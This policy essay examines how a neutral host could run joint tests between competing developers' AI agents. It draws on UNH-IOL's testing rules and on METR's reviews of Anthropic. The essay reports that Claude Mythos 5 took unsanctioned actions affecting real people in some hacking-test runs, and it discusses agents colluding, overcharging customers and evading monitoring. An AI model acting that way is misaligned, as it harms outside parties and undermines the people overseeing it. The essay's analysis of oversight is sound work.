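Outside reviews can rest on evidence that the public cannot check, and joint tests would share this weakness. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. The three METR researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review and did neither, but the public still cannot check the judgement about monitoring against those examples.

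Anthropic has since changed its terms. In October 2026 it gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can no longer veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into them. As a useful safeguard, METR may disclose whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November.

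### How the New Hampshire laboratory stays neutral

The University of New Hampshire InterOperability Laboratory (UNH-IOL), which tested wireless products before the Wi-Fi logo existed, has worked out many of the rules that a host of cross-developer tests for AI agents would need. The university trains students there and does not compete with the vendors.

UNH-IOL's *Usage Agreement Document* (2018) sets the terms for every company that takes part. An annual member pays a fee and, if it schedules tests, leaves an equivalent product with current software in the laboratory for at least 18 months so that other members can test against it. A newcomer therefore always finds partners, unlike a vendor at a thinly attended Connectathon. The common agreement also reduces paperwork, because twenty companies need only 20 agreements if each signs with one host, but 190 if every pair signs its own.

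A member can test an unreleased product without leaving a prototype in the shared collection if it promises in writing to supply the finished product on release. When a member blames someone else's product for a problem at a group event, the laboratory's staff send a description of the problem to the technical contacts for every product involved.

Each member may publish its own results, but it may publish negative information about another company only if both have agreed in writing. A member may say that a product was "UNH-IOL tested" only if it gives the exact version, the test date and the revision of the test plan. It may not claim to be certified, or to be the first or only company to pass. Under ETSI's looser practice, TASSTA advertised that it had been tested without mentioning its results.

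The laboratory's plugfests are more secretive. UNH-IOL's *UNH Mutual Non-Disclosure Agreement* (2015), written for an event on open network equipment, required guests to keep all test activities and results confidential and allowed them to use what they learned only to test their own products' interoperability. But Light Reading's *UNH Interoperability Lab Releases Open Networking Interoperability Results* reports that the laboratory published a list of product combinations that had passed at one of these plugfests.

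### Two unreleased agents in one test

Suppose Larch, an agent that books business travel, and Rowan, an agent that sells hotel rooms, come from competing developers, and neither is on the market. A neutral host wants to test whether the two agents can agree on a booking.

Neither developer has to share its model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Each can run its agent on its own servers and give the host an address for reaching it, and the host relays messages between the agents. UNH-IOL similarly lets members reach each other's products only through defined network connections. The host should connect to the complete agents, because the software around a model affects what it does. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, made this point in October, according to EconoTimes.

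Without the weights, the host cannot confirm that Larch stayed the same from Monday to Friday, so it would have to rely on the developer's promise to freeze the version. If the host ran both agents itself, it could control the versions, but it would then hold both rivals' weights, which are their most valuable secrets. Attackers already target hosts. METR (2026) reported that thieves stole one of its access keys for public models in March and that attackers probed its systems in May. METR believes that they reached no sensitive information. Most developers would probably refuse to share their weights.

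The bookings and payments should be fake, and the agents should have no internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking test in which UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs (21%), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In four other incidents, a testing partner's configuration mistake connected Claude models to the internet, although the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026)). Hotel bookings are much less dangerous than hacking exercises, but a host should still check its isolation before each session. UNH-IOL accepts no liability for damage, and companies outside the test could hardly be expected to accept that rule.

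The host then has to control who can read what:

| Record | Larch's developer | Rowan's developer | Host | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages between the agents | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Larch's instructions, reasoning and tool use | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Rowan's instructions, reasoning and tool use | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Result for the pair | Yes | Yes | Yes | If both agree |
| Larch's average over all partners | Yes | No | Yes | If its developer agrees |

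The host needs the agents' private reasoning to find the cause of a failure. If Larch asks for "two nights from Friday" and Rowan books the wrong week, the messages may look sensible. Only the reasoning would show how each agent interpreted "Friday". Developers may hesitate to share it, but four let METR read the reasoning of their internal models.

Each developer also receives everything the other agent writes and could train its own model on that text to imitate a rival. If Larch has 3,000 conversations spread over 19 partners, about 158 of them are with Rowan. If Rowan writes five 200-word messages in each, Larch would receive about 158,000 words of Rowan's text. That is too little to copy a model's general abilities but might be enough to imitate how it bargains.

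UNH-IOL's bans on reverse engineering do not mention training, so a host for agents would need an explicit ban on training on rivals' messages. It would be hard to enforce, although the host could put invented hotel names in the messages and later check whether a rival's model knew them. The ban's limits would also be unclear, because if Larch misunderstands Rowan, Larch's developer has to fix the fault, and the fix will reflect what Rowan wrote. A workable rule might let the developer use the host's description of the fault and write its own training examples, but require it to delete Rowan's messages.

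Competitors who meet also have to comply with antitrust law. UNH-IOL's plugfest agreement forbids guests to discuss prices, sales plans or business forecasts. Agents could break such a rule even if no engineer discussed prices, for example if Rowan bargained using a hotel's real rates, so the host should supply invented prices. The host should also keep its calendar private, because a sudden week-long booking could reveal that a rival is about to release a new version.

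Publishing the results is awkward because a failure reflects on both developers. Even a list of only the successful pairs can reveal the failures. If 20 agents all meet and the list has 379 of the 380 ordered pairs, anyone can work out which pair failed. The host could avoid this by not saying which pairs it tried, but buyers would then learn less. It could instead publish the types of fault and the overall failure rate, much as ETSI does, and reserve the right, as METR does, to say when a redaction mattered.

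Confidentiality would become a problem if Larch overcharged customers in the tests and its developer released it anyway. UNH-IOL says it is not a regulator, and its agreement has no procedure for warning the public. A host that tests agents that spend money would need one, and its members would have to accept it before the first test.

### Which organisation could do it

| Possible host | Relevant experience | Main difficulty |
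|---|---|---|
| Standards body, such as ETSI or the OpenID Foundation | Runs events for competing vendors and can correct a faulty specification | Little experience of judging how language models behave |
| Government institute | Tests advanced models and compares methods with other countries | Developers may fear that results will reach regulators |
| Non-profit evaluator, such as METR | Has handled several rivals' secrets in one project | Small staff, and access that a developer can withdraw |
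| Industry forum | Members can fund tests and agree on rules quickly | The largest companies may set rules that suit them |
| University laboratory, such as UNH-IOL | Decades of neutral testing between vendors | Would have to build up expertise in AI |

The strongest criticism of the non-profits concerns their independence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small, that its staff have close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses such ties and says it shares a research centre with some AI company staff. An accountant with similar connections to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

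This matters less in a joint test than in a review of one company. Larch's and Rowan's developers read the same messages, and either would object to a verdict that unfairly favoured the other. But both might prefer to hide a fault that made the whole market look unsafe, so the host would still need funding that did not depend on pleasing them.

NIST, a government laboratory, would probably need new terms to host cross-developer tests. Its *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* counts data as a company's proprietary information if the company produced it alone, at its own facilities and at private expense. A transcript that two companies' agents produced together does not clearly fit that definition.

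Several organisations can also share the roles. NIST describes a plugfest for electricity grid equipment where a NIST engineer was the independent observer. An energy standards board had approved the specification, and a separate laboratory was to test and certify the products. For agents, a standards body could maintain the protocol and the scenarios, a laboratory could run the tests, and a government institute could observe. No single organisation would then need all the skills or control the whole process.

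Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to escape human control, and worries that it is premature to talk of outsiders "verifying" and "auditing" AI risk. This objection is weaker for a hotel-booking test, since the host can check the date, price and room, but it applies fully if the host also wants to test for collusion.

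### What could make developers take part

Large buyers have the best record of getting suppliers to take tests like these. Mobile operators made GCF certification hard to avoid even though no law required it, and a bank or government department could likewise refuse agents that had not passed joint tests. But its contracts would have to name a particular test, and no suitable one exists yet. Buyers also have less influence over a developer whose product they cannot do without, as Apple showed with the iPhone.

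A logo works when customers can associate it with a problem they have had. People who bought wireless cards knew which device had failed to connect, but a traveller with the wrong hotel room may not know that two agents were involved. A logo would therefore probably persuade company IT managers before it persuaded the public.

Platforms such as payment networks or online stores for agents could admit only agents that had passed the tests, much as Bluetooth's licence makes qualification a condition of using its name and patents. But a platform that sells its own agent might choose tests that favour that agent, the kind of conflict of interest that the Digital Markets Act tries to control.

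American fire insurers supported the product tester Underwriters Laboratories in its early days in the 1890s because faulty electrical equipment caused claims. An insurer today could charge less to cover a company whose agents had passed joint tests. But it would first need to know how often agents from different developers cause losses and whether tested agents cause fewer, and confidential test results would not help it find out.

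Of these pressures, only law can influence a developer that doesn't need customers' approval, but lawmakers have so far focused on the risks of individual models.

### Rules and proposals at the end of 2026

The EU has the most developed rules. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply, but it does not require developers to test their agents with a competitor's. European standards bodies are to write standards that replace the Code by 2027. *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, 2025) calls the Code the first governance framework to acknowledge the risks of interactions between agents, but only part of what is needed. Both writers work for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which promotes this subject.

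In the United States, NIST began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, which encourages industry to write standards and open protocols for agents and supports research on their security and identity. Because interoperability is one of its main aims, the initiative is the most natural host for joint tests, but NIST cannot require companies to use a standard. Separately, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

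Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. As The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signers promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so even a strict version would have left out developers whose agents will interact with many others.

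Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed stronger measures. In September 2026 he called for evaluators such as METR to work inside every leading AI company. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The plan addresses the dangers of a single company's models and does not propose joint tests, though they could fit into that wait.

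| Measure | Can it compel a company? | Outside testing | Interaction between developers' agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The Act can; the Code is voluntary | In some cases | Acknowledged as a risk, with no joint tests |
| NIST's agent initiative | No | No requirement | Interoperability is an aim |
| White House accord | No, a pledge | Promised | No specific commitment |
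| Paris Call | No, a pledge | "Where appropriate" | No specific commitment |
| Amodei's November proposal | Yes, if Congress passed it | Compulsory | Not included |

A federal law could also prevent states from trying out joint tests if it covered only single models and barred states from going further. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges an earlier, leaked draft bill from Anthropic not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

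### Whether early mandates favour large companies

*AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". On this view, large companies support rules that they can afford and smaller rivals cannot.

The size of the problem depends on the price of each test conversation. Suppose a law required 50 scenarios with 3,000 conversations each for every new version of an agent. The tests would cost $4,500 per version at three cents a conversation and $750,000 at $5. At the higher price, testing four versions a year would cost $3 million, which is 0.06% of revenue for a developer with $5 billion and 60% for a startup with $5 million. Almost any developer could afford to test simple tasks, but a mandate to test complex ones could drive small developers out of the market.

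Large developers would also have more influence over the tests, because they have the staff to attend every meeting and the agents that everyone else wants to work with. The EU study of social networks contains a similar warning about compulsory interoperability.

But small companies have often gained the most from joint testing, as small phone makers did from GCF's certificate. A startup today can buy access to a large developer's released agent, but it cannot test against the next version or ask the developer to fix a fault.

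A law could therefore require only the largest developers to keep a current agent available at a neutral host, as UNH-IOL's members do with their products, and to provide an engineer to answer questions about failures. Smaller developers could test against these agents when they chose, for a modest fee. But those few agents could become unofficial golden units, so the host would also need to pair smaller developers with each other.
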